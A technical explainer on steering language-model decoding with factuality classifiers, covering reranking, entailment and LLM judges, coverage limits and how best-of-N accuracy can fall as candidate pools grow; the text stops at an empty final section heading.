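# Steering text generation with external factuality classifiers at decode time: how it works and how it fails

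## Decoding, factuality classifiers and the gap between a score and the truth

A large language model generates text one token at a time, and no step checks whether the text is true. Steering with an external factuality classifier adds a second model, the guide classifier, which scores the text so far or possible continuations by how factual they look. A selection rule then uses the scores to favour some wordings over others.

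The approach is attractive because it doesn't require retraining the language model, and one classifier can in principle guide any model whose output it can read. Other methods work on the model's internal states instead. Inference-time intervention pushes a network's activations in a "truthful" direction, and DESCAPE, from *Look Before You Leap* (Ryu, Yun and colleagues, 2026), is built around a small probe that reads the middle layers. But classifiers make mistakes, and a procedure that searches for high-scoring text can end up selecting text that the classifier has wrongly scored as factual.

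### How a model produces text

The units of text are tokens: words or fragments of words, usually tens of thousands of them in a model's vocabulary. Given a prompt and the text so far, the model computes a raw number (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary and converts these numbers into probabilities. A decoding rule picks one token and appends it, and the model runs again on the longer text until it produces a token that means "stop". For a prompt x and an output y made of tokens y₁ to y_T, the probability of the whole output is the product of the steps:

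P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | y₁, x) · … · P(y_T | y₁ … y_T₋₁, x)

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token. In an example from *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023), the most probable token after "I start a pot of" is "coffee". This rule takes little compute, but it can miss a much more probable sentence that requires a slightly less probable token now. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping the K most probable partial texts, extending each with every possible next token, and again keeping the K most probable.

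Sampling draws the next token at random in proportion to its probability. The temperature setting divides the logits before the draw. A temperature near zero reproduces greedy decoding, a temperature of one leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and a temperature above one flattens them. Many systems also use top-p sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Repeated sampling can produce different texts from the same prompt, and a classifier can then choose among them.

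*From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, a survey of decoding algorithms by Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024), gives reasons to doubt that the most probable text is the best. When researchers searched exhaustively for the most probable output of translation models, they often got the empty string. In the survey's analogy, a coin lands heads with probability 0.51, so the most probable sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads, which almost nobody will ever see. Probability under a language model measures how text tends to continue. It carries some information about truth because true sentences are common in the training data, but popular errors are common there too.

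### Groundedness and factuality

*Trusted Source Alignment in Large Language Models* (Bashlovkina, Kuang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model asked to summarise a bogus recipe for a cow-egg omelette. A summary that conveys all the steps is a good summary, and it is grounded, meaning that the given source supports it. But it is not factual, because a factual summary must be true of the world whatever the source says, and cows do not lay eggs.

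Papers often call groundedness "faithfulness", and some also call it "factuality". *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) attributes this inconsistency to whether each author takes the input document or the world as the "fact". It adopts the distinction between the two terms that Maynez, Narayan and colleagues made in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020).

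A groundedness classifier can also penalise true statements. One of the BBC articles that Maynez and colleagues used describes Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London but never gives the year of the election. A model's summary correctly added "2016". A strict classifier should score the summary lower for this, because the year isn't in the article. It is less clear how often this happens. Maynez and colleagues found that over 90% of what summarisers added from outside the source was wrong, whereas Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual!*, report that much unsupported content is true.

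Newer models still show a gap between answering from a supplied document and answering factual questions from memory. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) tested the two separately in *The FACTS Leaderboard*. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 69.9% on the document task and 30.7% from memory, while OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2% on the document task and 57.1% from memory.

A groundedness score also gives almost no information about whether the source is accurate. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) had models write text from true data and from counterfactual versions of the same 912 items. When the language model Kimi judged faithfulness on a scale from 1 to 5, the counterfactual texts scored 0.049 points lower than those based on true data. A groundedness measure should not depend on whether the source is true, so it cannot replace a fact-check.

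The distinction matters in practice for web search, because the assistant picks its own sources. Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, tested four assistants on 100 misinformation-prone claims. For GPT-5, 84.5% of the statements they checked were supported by at least one cited page, but only 75.5% were supported by a page from a credible outlet. Pages from poorly rated outlets supported 1.4%, so most of the nine-point gap probably comes from statements supported only by unrated sites.

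### What goes into a factuality classifier and what comes out

Entailment models are the oldest kind of factuality classifier in common use. They take two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and output the probabilities that the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. To score a summary, one uses source text as the premise and summary text as the hypothesis. SummaC, a widely used version, compares individual sentences of the source and the summary and combines the results into one number.

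Researchers have also trained models specifically to score factuality. These take a source and a summary (or a single claim) and return one number, usually between 0 and 1. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) examined three of them in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*. AlignScore is a RoBERTa model, a small text encoder, tuned on a mixture of tasks. MiniCheck is a Flan-T5 model trained on synthetic examples. UniEval turns the problem into a yes-or-no question. All three are far smaller than the models they might guide, which matters when a method calls the classifier thousands of times for one answer.

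Question-answering metrics also compare the source with the summary, but indirectly. They generate questions about the content, look for the answers in both texts, and score how closely the answers match. If the summary puts the election in May and the source puts it in June, the question "When was the election?" gets two different answers, which reveals the error. QuestEval is the standard example.

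Long answers mix true and false statements, so a single score for the whole text conceals a lot. Claim-splitting pipelines deal with this by checking statements one at a time. In the version that Vykopal and colleagues used, a language model

1. cuts the response into minimal statements and discards questions, instructions and other material that asserts nothing;
2. rewrites each statement so that it stands alone, replacing "he" with a name, for example;
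3. receives the five most relevant passages, each 500 characters long, from the cited pages;
4. labels the statement supported, contradicted or unverifiable.

The final output is the share of statements that the evidence supports. Its meaning depends entirely on the evidence used in step 3. Vykopal and colleagues allowed only the pages that the assistant had cited, so they measured groundedness. FActScore, an earlier pipeline of the same type, checks statements against Wikipedia, so its score is closer to factual precision, the share of a text's claims that are verifiably true.

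A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model that receives instructions, the source and the text to be checked, and returns a verdict without any special training. The prompt in *Averaging Bias* (2026) contains a document and one summary sentence and asks for a 0 or a 1, with the instruction "Be conservative: when in doubt, label the sentence as not faithful." Cheng and colleagues ask for one verdict on a whole response, which fails if it contains even one ungrounded claim.

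These judges were trained on much of the internet, and their background knowledge affects their verdicts. Ramprasad and Wallace gave GPT-4o-mini Wikipedia-style documents, some from a dataset of deliberately falsified articles. With true documents, the judge scored an unsupported summary above a supported one in 0.2% of cases. With false documents, where the unsupported summary happened to be true, the figure rose to 3.1%. That rate is still low, but the increase suggests that the judge's scores slightly reflected factuality, even though it was instructed to measure groundedness.

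### The common target

All the steering methods aim at the same mathematical object. Let x be the prompt, including any source document; let y be a complete output; and let c be the condition that y should meet, namely that it is factual, or that it is grounded. Bayes' rule gives

P(y | x, c) ∝ P(y | x) · P(c | y, x)

The left side is the distribution we want to sample from, which is the model's distribution over outputs given that they meet the condition. P(y | x) is the unmodified language model. The guide classifier supplies P(c | y, x), the probability that a particular output meets the condition. The sign ∝ means "proportional to"; the full rule divides by P(c | x), which is the same for every y and so doesn't affect comparisons between outputs. *TRACE Back from the Future* (Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck, 2025) describes controlling a model at decode time as a problem of probabilistic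 reasoning, and the language model doesn't need new training for each new condition.

Most practical methods raise the classifier term to a power λ, the guidance strength, and use P(y | x) · P(c | y, x)^λ. At λ = 0 the classifier has no effect, at λ = 1 the formula is Bayes' rule, and larger values give the classifier more weight relative to the language model.

*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) gives the claim that Thomas Edison developed the telephone as an example of factual error; the credit belongs to Alexander Graham Bell. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives the Edison sentence a probability of 0.6 and the Bell sentence 0.4, and a guide classifier scores them 0.2 and 0.9. Multiplying each probability by its score gives 0.12 and 0.36, so after rescaling, the Bell sentence has a probability of 75%. With λ = 2, which squares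 the classifier scores, it has 93%.

If the prompt contains a document that wrongly credits Edison, a classifier that measures groundedness might well return 0.9 for Edison and 0.2 for Bell. The same formula then gives Edison 87%, and 97% at λ = 2. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, but the formula favors whatever property the classifier measures, and a higher λ favors it more strongly.

Nobody can compute the target by listing every possible y, so each method approximates it, and the classifier can enter at three points.

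- **On the finished text.** Reranking, or best-of-N, generates N complete outputs and keeps the one with the highest classifier score. It needs nothing from the language model except its outputs, so it works through a commercial interface.
- **On each token.** Weighted decoding multiplies the model's probability for each candidate token by a classifier score for that token. This requires access to the next-token probabilities, which, as Welleck and colleagues note, providers increasingly withhold. "Works with any model" therefore needs a qualification here.
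- **On a search over continuations.** The program keeps several partial texts, scores them at intervals, extends the promising ones and drops the rest.

Any method that acts before the text is complete has to score a partial text, but the condition c applies to the whole output, and half a sentence is often neither true nor false. The correct score for a partial text is an average over all its possible endings, weighted by how likely the model is to write each one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 20 tokens left to write, there are about 10⁹⁴ endings. Some methods sample a few of them. Others, such as *FUDGE* (2021), train a classifier to read the unfinished text and predict whether the finished text will satisfy c.

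### The score as a proxy

P(c | y, x) in the formula is a true probability, but a guide classifier only estimates it, and often estimates something slightly different. Maynez and colleagues compared an entailment score with human judgments of the same summaries and found that it correlated at 0.431 with groundedness and at 0.264 with factuality. Using such a score to steer text toward truth therefore relies on a moderate correlation at best.

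The judges of 2025 are far stronger models, yet they are still unreliable at the part of the job that matters most for steering. Cheng and colleagues compared several with human ratings of 320 responses. The precision and recall that they published imply that the raters found 252 responses grounded and 68 ungrounded, and that the judges accepted the following numbers of each:

| Judge | Agreement with humans | Grounded responses accepted (of 252) | Ungrounded responses accepted (of 68) |
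|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, original prompt | 80.9% | 249 | 58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, revised prompt | 75.9% | 210 | 35 |
| GPT-5, revised prompt | 71.6% | 183 | 22 |

The judge with the highest overall agreement accepted 85% of the ungrounded responses. Its agreement looks high only because most responses were grounded; accepting every response would have given 78.8% agreement. Cheng and colleagues sensibly used a measure that gives equal weight to both classes to choose the other two judges for their benchmark. GPT-5 still accepted about a third of the ungrounded responses and rejected more than a quarter of the grounded ones.

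The last column counts false acceptances, which are wrong outputs that the classifier passes as correct. These errors somewhat blur the ranking of models in a benchmark, but they do more damage in steering, because the method generates or weighs many alternatives and moves towards whichever scores highest. Random errors would be a nuisance, but if the classifier reliably scores a certain kind of text too high, selection will push the output towards that kind of text.

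When guided text gets a better factuality score than unguided text, the text may be truer, the method may have found text that the classifier misjudges, or both. The classifier's score cannot distinguish these cases because it rises in all of them. Telling them apart requires a held-out evaluator, such as a human rater or a metric, that was not used in the steering and preferably does not make the same errors as the classifier.

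## Choosing among finished outputs

Reranking is the simplest way to use a guide classifier, because the classifier only scores finished texts. The language model generates N candidates, either by repeated sampling or by a beam search that keeps its N best texts to the end, and the program returns the candidate with the highest classifier score.

*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) credits the standard version of this method to Cobbe and colleagues, who sampled many solutions to each mathematics problem and ranked them with a trained verifier. The method suits factuality classifiers because they are trained on complete summaries or claims. Here they score complete text, so there is no need to predict how a partial sentence will end.

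Choosing the candidate with the highest classifier score ignores the language model's probabilities. The model affects only which texts enter the pool. In the formula P(y | x) · P(c | y, x)^λ, this choice corresponds to a very large λ applied to only N texts. A candidate is chosen over one that is a thousand times more probable if its classifier score is 0.01 higher.

When each output is simply right or wrong, the success rate of reranking splits into two factors:

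P(chosen output is correct) = P(at least one candidate is correct) × P(classifier picks a correct one, if there is one)

The first factor is the coverage, and the classifier has no effect on it. Most research has gone into the second.

### Entailment models as rerankers

Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019), in *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, were the first to rerank summaries with entailment models. Existing systems made enough errors to justify the attempt. Crowdworkers checked 100 summaries from each of three systems that summarised CNN and Daily Mail news articles (the CNN/DM dataset), and found errors in 8%, 25% and 26% of them. One error was the statement that Prince George, then a toddler, was due to give birth to her second child.

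The scoring rule compares every sentence of a summary with every sentence of the article. For each summary sentence it keeps the highest entailment probability that any article sentence gives, and then it averages over the summary:

σ(S) = (1/n) Σⱼ max_d N(d, sⱼ)

Here N(d, sⱼ) is the probability that article sentence d entails summary sentence sⱼ, and n is the number of sentences in the summary. Taking the maximum over article sentences makes sense because one is enough to support a summary sentence. Averaging over summary sentences is more doubtful, since Falke and colleagues counted a summary as incorrect if it had even one incorrect sentence. Suppose one summary's sentences score 0.99, 0.99 and 0.30, and another's score 0.75 each. The first summary has the higher average, 0.76 compared with 0.75, although it contains the sentence most likely to be false.

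Falke and colleagues first tried five entailment models on validation articles. They drew five candidate summaries per article from one system's beam search, and kept the 107 articles that had both a correct and an incorrect candidate. Beam search's top candidate was incorrect for 42.1% of these articles. Choosing with two of the entailment models raised this error rate. ESIM and InferSent, two networks from 2017, lowered it slightly, to 39.3% and 38.3%. BERT, then a new and much stronger text encoder, lowered it to 28.0%. It replaced an incorrect summary with a correct one for 25 articles and did the reverse for 10.

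The final test used ESIM to rerank all 100 beam candidates for each of 100 new articles. The share of incorrect summaries rose from 26% to 29%.

This experiment shows that ESIM didn't help, but it is only weak evidence that ESIM did harm. ESIM fixed 11 summaries and broke 14, and coin flips would give a split at least that uneven about 69% of the time. Later papers nevertheless cite the experiment as the case where reranking backfired, and one wrongly describes ESIM as the best ranking model. BERT had done far better on the validation articles, but Falke and colleagues did not have their fine-tuned version available when they ran the final test, so the experiment doesn't show what BERT would have done.

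The individual errors are more informative than the total. For example, one article reported that a house "built for former Australian prime minister Malcolm Fraser and his wife" had opened for inspection a day after his death. One candidate sentence correctly described the home as built for the Frasers. Another contained the false claim that the home "was built for inspection, just a day after his sudden passing". All five models gave the false sentence an entailment probability of at least 96%, and only BERT scored the correct one higher, at 99%.

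Falke and colleagues suggest two causes. The first is domain shift, since the models were trained on general collections of sentence pairs (in ESIM's case, largely descriptions of photographs) and then applied to newswire. The second is the known tendency of entailment models to rely on word overlap. Nearly every word of "built for inspection, just a day after his sudden passing" appears in the article, so a model that mostly matches words is unlikely to reject it. This weakness is especially harmful in a reranker because summarisation systems often err by joining the subject of one clause to the object of another, which leaves the overlap intact.

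Accuracy on other tasks was also a poor predictor of accuracy as a reranker. Falke and colleagues built 373 pairs of one correct and one incorrect summary sentence and tested how often each model ranked the incorrect sentence higher. ESIM did so in 32.4% of pairs and BERT in 35.9%, while people chose the incorrect sentence in 16.1%. ESIM was therefore slightly better than BERT on isolated pairs, but much worse on whole summaries.

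Researchers have since trained entailment models on fact-checking data such as FEVER, as *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) recounts, but off-the-shelf models remain in use. *Faithful by Design* (2026) used a small general-purpose entailment model to score 1,800 summaries of clinical trials written by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It did not use the scores to choose among summaries, but anyone who did would again have to consider possible domain shift.

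Domain shift affects selectors built in 2026 too. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) describes one that learned from labelled examples which candidate answer to trust. Its training questions all asked for a single missing fact, such as who advised a certain person. On other types of question, it rejected correct candidates. It also favoured long answers that listed several names, because the training labels counted a list as correct if any item matched.

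### Ranking by one metric at a time

By 2023, classifiers for checking summaries existed, and Wan, Liu and colleagues (2023) used them directly to rank candidate summaries in *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization*. Their summariser, BART-large (406 million parameters), produced ten candidates per article by beam search. They tested on CNN/DM, where BART copies a lot and makes few errors, and on XSum, a set of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, where it makes many.

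The study used four groundedness metrics. BS-Fact uses a neural network's representation of word meaning to measure how closely the words in the summary match words in the article. FactCC is a trained classifier that labels a summary consistent or inconsistent with the article. DAE checks the grammatical links between words, such as which subject goes with which verb, and reports an error rate, so lower is better. QuestEval answers the same questions using the summary and the article, then compares the answers.

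Wan and colleagues ranked the same ten candidates by each metric in turn and measured the winners with all four. These are the results on XSum:

| Candidates ranked by | BS-Fact | FactCC | DAE (errors) | QuestEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search (no classifier) | 89.45 | 22.97 | 63.49 | 37.05 |
| BS-Fact | 90.15 | 22.10 | 56.33 | 37.98 |
| FactCC | 89.44 | 41.93 | 63.47 | 37.01 |
| DAE | 89.54 | 23.27 | 50.82 | 37.28 |
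| QuestEval | 89.61 | 23.07 | 60.35 | 41.17 |
| Composite of all four | 89.79 | 40.11 | 51.48 | 40.10 |

Ranking by FactCC nearly doubles the FactCC score, from 22.97 to 41.93, but the other three metrics don't change. A paper that reported only FactCC would have claimed a large gain in groundedness, even though the selected summaries were no better by the other metrics.

FactCC may catch real errors that the others miss. The table doesn't rule this out, because no human raters judged the summaries that FactCC alone selected. But it probably explains little of the gain, since FactCC's correlation with human judgments of XSum summaries was only 0.07.

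The other metrics transfer better. The table gives a rough measure of how much, because ranking by a metric produces the largest gain on that metric that the ten candidates allow. The largest possible reduction in DAE is 12.67 points. Ranking by BS-Fact achieves 7.16 points, or 57% of that reduction, and ranking by QuestEval achieves 25%. Ranking by BS-Fact also achieves 23% of the possible gain in QuestEval. Ranking by DAE transfers less well, achieving 13% of the possible gain in BS-Fact and 6% in QuestEval. Ranking by any of the three achieves less than 2% of the possible gain in FactCC.

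Wan and colleagues write in the main text that ranking outputs by one metric often overfits to it and lowers the scores on others, which is hard to reconcile with their statement in an appendix that optimising one metric generally improves the others. Across both datasets, there are 24 cases in which outputs were ranked by one metric and measured by another. The second metric improved in 16 of them, got worse in six and stayed the same in two.

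The appendix is right about the direction but misleading about the size, since several of the improvements are a few hundredths of a point. The warning about harm is also exaggerated. The largest drop was 1.42 points, in the FactCC score when QuestEval was used to rank the CNN/DM candidates. Optimising one metric usually left the others almost unchanged, which is easy to miss if one only checks that nothing got worse.

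### The composite and the human raters

To avoid depending on one metric, Wan and colleagues combined all four. They fitted a linear regression to human judgments of groundedness, which gave this score:

composite = 0.29 · FactCC − 0.29 · DAE + 1.97 · BS-Fact + 0.94 · QuestEval − 1.91

The composite had a correlation of 0.37 with a separate set of human annotations, compared with 0.30 for BS-Fact, the best single metric. Ranking outputs by the composite also improves all four metrics (last row of the table), but this isn't an independent check because the composite includes all four.

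The regression weights are also a misleading guide to which metrics drive the selection. BS-Fact has by far the largest weight, but it seldom decides the winner because its values barely differ between candidates. On XSum, ranking raised the composite by about 12 points (with all scores expressed as percentages). FactCC rose by 17.14 points, which at its weight of 0.29 accounts for about 5 of the 12, while BS-Fact accounts for less than 1. About two-fifths of the gain therefore came from FactCC, whose improvement had no effect on any of the other metrics. Fitting a score to human judgments determines how well it predicts them on ordinary summaries, but in a reranker a metric's influence also depends on how widely its values vary among the candidates.

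Human raters were the held-out evaluator. Three crowdworkers judged each of 200 summaries per dataset and method, and a majority vote decided whether each summary was free of factual errors. On XSum, ranking by the composite raised the share of fully factual summaries from 43.5% to 49.5%. The share with a major error fell from 44.5% to 36.5%, while the share with a minor error rose from 12% to 14%. On CNN/DM, the fully factual share rose from 98.0% to 98.5%, a difference of one summary in 200.

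The XSum result probably reflects a real improvement, but the difference is only 12 summaries. If the two sets of ratings were independent, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 23% of the time. Because they cover the same articles, the true uncertainty is likely somewhat smaller. The gain over plain greedy decoding, which scored 45.0% and needs neither ten candidates nor a classifier, was 4.5 points. FactCC rose by 17 points and DAE errors fell by 12. The classifier scores correctly showed an improvement, but made it look two or three times as large as people found it.

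Raters also compared how informative the summaries were, on a scale from −100 (everyone picks this method as the worst) to 100 (everyone picks it as the best). Reranking lowered the score from 1.8 to 1.0 on XSum, a negligible change, and from 8.5 to −2.8 on CNN/DM. The larger drop suggests that on CNN/DM, where almost nothing was left to correct, reranking made the summaries slightly less informative with no visible benefit.

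### Language models as rerankers

Prompted judges have since replaced many of the small classifiers. Ri, Deas and McKeown (2025), in *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization*, gave Llama-3.1-8B left-leaning and right-leaning articles and asked it to summarise one side's view in one sentence. The model wrote nine versions. Another language model, Qwen2.5-14B, rated each from 1 to 5 for groundedness and for completeness, and the program kept the highest-rated one. Human annotators then compared the points in each summary with those in the articles.

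Groundedness, here the share of a summary's points that the right articles support, rose from 0.642 to 0.673. The average number of supported points per summary rose from 1.338 to 1.544, while unsupported points fell only from 0.765 to 0.735. About four-fifths of the improvement therefore came from adding supported points, so the reranker made summaries more complete but did little to reduce fabrication.

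The judge's limited accuracy may explain why so few disappeared. Ri and colleagues had tested possible judges on summaries with planted errors, such as reversals of what an article said. Qwen2.5-14B's ratings correlated well with the true groundedness, at 0.616. Yet it picked the more grounded of two summaries of the same articles only 51.9% of the time, where guessing gives 50%, and reranking depends on this kind of comparison. Ties probably account for part of the low score, because a judge that can only answer with a whole number from 1 to 5 will often give both summaries the same rating. AlignScore, a much smaller model trained for the purpose, picked correctly 77.3% of the time, but Ri and colleagues reserved it for evaluation.

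Even these figures may overstate the judges' accuracy, because planted errors are easier to spot than natural ones. *RewardBench 2* (2025) tests whether reward models, which score answers in place of a human rater, can find the one accurate answer among four. Some of the wrong answers come from models instructed to insert subtle mistakes, and others from models that made mistakes on their own. The test was hardest when all the wrong answers contained natural errors, which are the only kind in a reranker's pool.

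Using several judges helps a little. In *MAMM-Refine* (2025), a panel of different language models was better than a single model at finding the more faithful of two summaries, by 7.7% on interview transcripts and 3.2% on meeting transcripts. The advantage was smaller with three candidates. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2025) added a factuality check to an ordinary reward model, which improved its choices among answers by GPT-4o, a stronger model than the one doing the checking. The system also checks whether answers obey instructions about length and format, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the factuality check. Separating these effects matters because *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) found that several scores designed as factuality rewards for training favoured answers for their length, format or brevity.

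### When no candidate is right

A perfect classifier would still fail if every candidate were wrong. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) has the best measurement of how often this happens. It tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on roughly 1,700 questions with short answers that are hard to guess, such as who wrote a certain book or which company makes a certain vehicle. Each question was sampled 1,000 times, and in 56% of cases all 1,000 answers were wrong.

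To choose among the answers they trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the language model's internal activations. It is not an external classifier in the sense used here, but a reranker can use its score in the same way. The average accuracy of each method was:

| How the answer was chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding, one answer | 21.2% |
| Most common of 1,000 answers | 22.0% |
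| Highest probe score among 1,000 | 23.7% |
| Highest probe score, with the right answer added by hand if missing | 32.0% |
| Perfect selection among 1,000 | 44.3% |

The pool contained a correct answer for 44.3% of the questions (the coverage), and when it did, the probe picked a correct one about 53% of the time. Selecting with the probe added 2.5 points to greedy decoding. Adding the missing correct answers to the pool gained another 8.3 points with the same probe, so many of the failures came from missing candidates rather than from the classifier. In 9% of the questions, the probe scored the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never generated it. Larger models encode more of these facts and should have higher coverage, but they also encode some facts that they almost never generate.

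One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma 2 9B assigned a probability of 0.761 to "BMW" and 0.012 to "Volvo". The probe scored "Volvo" higher. With 1,000 samples, "Volvo" is almost certain to appear, and reranking corrects the error. With ten samples, it appears about 11% of the time, and otherwise reranking can only select a wrong answer. The full name, "Volvo Buses", got the highest probe score but never appeared in 1,000 samples.

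Coverage is easy to overestimate on multiple-choice tests because a model that knows nothing can achieve high coverage by guessing. *Self-Repulsive Sampling for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) points out that ten random guesses at a question with four options include the right one with probability 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94.37%. With five options, the probability is still 89%.

In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu (2026) used a probe on Llama-3.1-8B's activations to choose among several sampled answers to each of 1,273 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Perfect selection among ten samples would have scored 94.2%. Ten random guesses per question would include the right answer about as often, so this score is weak evidence of how much medicine the model knows or how much a realistic classifier could gain.

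Liu also compared the probe with majority voting, which takes the most common answer and needs no classifier at all:

| Samples | Probe picks | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70.6% | 69.2% |
| 5 | 71.3% | 71.8% |
| 10 | 70.7% | 72.7% |

Both the probe and voting improved on a single answer, which was right about 65% of the time. With three samples, the probe was 1.4 points ahead of the vote, or about 18 questions, which could easily be chance (p = 0.17). With ten samples, the vote was 2 points ahead (p = 0.053). The probe was only weakly able to tell right answers from wrong ones. On the test questions, it scored a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one about 61% of the time. Comparing the probe only with a single answer would have shown a gain of 5 points, but not that voting does as well or better.

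Voting can't choose a right answer that is in the minority. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) measured how often this happens, using logs of repeated attempts at the same problems. The share of problems with at least one correct answer rose to 88%, but the most common answer was right for only 45%, and further sampling hardly changed that 45%. A classifier that recognised rare correct answers could gain a great deal on the problems where voting missed them. Voting also requires answers that match exactly. Ten summaries of an article will usually be ten different texts, so there is no majority to count and a reranker has to rely on its classifier's score.

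## What happens as the number of candidates grows

Generating more candidates raises coverage, but it also produces more wrong outputs that the guide classifier might accept. Depending on how the program uses the scores, accuracy can level off well below coverage, or rise and then fall below that of a single random sample.

### Accepting or rejecting each candidate

Suppose the classifier accepts or rejects each candidate, and the program returns one of the accepted candidates at random. If the classifier accepts none, the program returns nothing, which counts as a failure. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the exact success rate of this rule from three probabilities: p, that a candidate is correct; τ, that the classifier accepts a correct candidate; and f, that it accepts a wrong one.

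A candidate is both correct and accepted with probability a = τp. The classifier also accepts a share f of the wrong candidates, so the probability that it accepts any given candidate is s = a + f(1 − p). It rejects all N with probability (1 − s)^N. An accepted candidate is correct with probability a/s, however many others are in the pool. Therefore

P(success) = (a/s) · (1 − (1 − s)^N)

As N grows, the second factor approaches 1 and the probability of success approaches a/s, the share of accepted candidates that are correct. Adding candidates raises the chance that the program has something to return, but not the chance that an accepted candidate is correct.

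If p = 0.3, τ = 0.9 and f = 0.2, then a = 0.27, s = 0.27 + 0.14 = 0.41, and the ceiling is 0.27/0.41, or about 66%.

| Candidates | Pool contains a correct one | Program returns a correct one | Program returns a wrong one | Program returns nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 27% | 14% | 59% |
| 2 | 51% | 43% | 22% | 35% |
| 5 | 83% | 61% | 32% | 7% |
| 10 | 97% | 66% | 34% | under 1% |

With one candidate, the classifier lowers success from 30% to 27%, because it rejects some correct outputs and there is no second attempt. A similar drop occurred in practice in Iyengar's data on software repairs, where filtering a single attempt through a language-model judge reduced the share of issues fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%.

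Reducing false acceptances helps more than accepting every correct output. In the example, halving f to 0.1 raises the ceiling to 79%, while increasing τ to 1 raises it only to 68%. The ceiling also depends heavily on the question. If only 5% of candidates are correct, the original classifier has a ceiling of 19%.

Averages over many questions can therefore be misleading. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves a competition mathematics problem 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, at least one of ten attempts would be correct 96% of the time. According to Iyengar, the real figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

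In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found the same kind of ceiling in code. They accepted solutions to short programming exercises that passed a benchmark's original tests, then checked the accepted solutions with a much larger set of tests. Even with unlimited attempts, some weaker models could not match GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, because their accepted solutions were correct less often than GPT-4o's first try.

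The analysis also included a penalty for returning a wrong solution. When the penalty was four times the reward for a correct solution, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that test. When the penalty was high enough, the best number was zero.

For a single question, correct and wrong outputs grow in the same proportion as N rises, so the formula alone doesn't explain why a small N would be best. In the worked example, unlimited sampling is best if the penalty for a wrong output is less than 1.93 times the value of a correct one, and not sampling is best if the penalty is greater. A small optimum appears when questions differ in difficulty. The model solves the easy ones within a few attempts, so later attempts mostly go to hard questions, where an accepted answer is more likely to be wrong. This matters for factuality because returning nothing is often better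 than returning a false statement.

### Taking the highest score

Rerankers usually return the candidate with the highest score instead of applying a threshold. Iyengar proves that, as the number of candidates grows, their success rate approaches the classifier's precision in the highest score band that candidates can reach. A large enough pool contains at least one candidate in that band, and the reranker picks from it, so the classifier's accuracy outside the band no longer affects the result.

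Suppose 60% of candidates are correct, and 1% of the correct ones and 2% of the wrong ones reach the top band. Correct candidates in the top band then make up 0.6% of all candidates, and wrong ones make up 0.8%. As the number of candidates grows, the chance that the selected one is correct approaches 0.6/1.4, or 43%, which is worse than the 60% from taking one sample at random.

Accuracy can still rise at first. Suppose that 69% of the correct candidates and 28% of the wrong ones land in a middle band, and the rest in a low one. This classifier is useful on ordinary outputs. Given one correct and one wrong candidate, it favours the correct one about 69% of the time, if a coin flip settles ties. Accuracy then changes as follows:

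| Candidates | Pool reaches the top band | Chosen output is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 60% |
| 5 | 7% | 75% |
| 20 | 25% | 70% |
| 50 | 51% | 61% |
| 100 | 76% | 52% |
| 500 | over 99% | 43% |

With 53 or more candidates, reranking is worse than not reranking. The classifier is the same, but reranking a larger pool depends more on its judgment of rare, very high-scoring outputs. The problem is worse on hard prompts. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) points out that if a pool contains only one correct candidate, adding wrong ones can only increase the chance of a false acceptance.

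*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) works out the case where scores follow bell curves. Let correct candidates have mean score μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and wrong ones μ_w and σ_w. Accuracy rises and then falls if correct candidates score higher on average but the scores of wrong ones are more spread out. The highest wrong score catches up with the highest correct score at roughly

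n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

This number is extremely sensitive to the spread. When the means differ by 1 and σ_c is 1, n* is about 3,000 if σ_w is 1.25 but about 7 if σ_w is 1.5. Yet classifiers with these two spreads would pick the correct output from a pair 73% and 71% of the time, so a test on pairs, a common way to evaluate a judge, would hardly distinguish them.

*Time to REFLECT* (2026) found that judges of AI research agents were less accurate when choosing from a set of candidates than when comparing two. Part of that drop is expected, because random guessing is also less accurate when there are more options.

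How well real scores pick out correct answers depends on the kind of question. Iyengar tested a score that combines many weaker verifiers. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the highest-scoring answer was right 86–93% of the time, compared with about 81% for a system of accept-or-reject judges. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the highest-scoring answer was right only about 43% of the time, compared with 46–49% for a single judge call.

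### Overoptimisation curves

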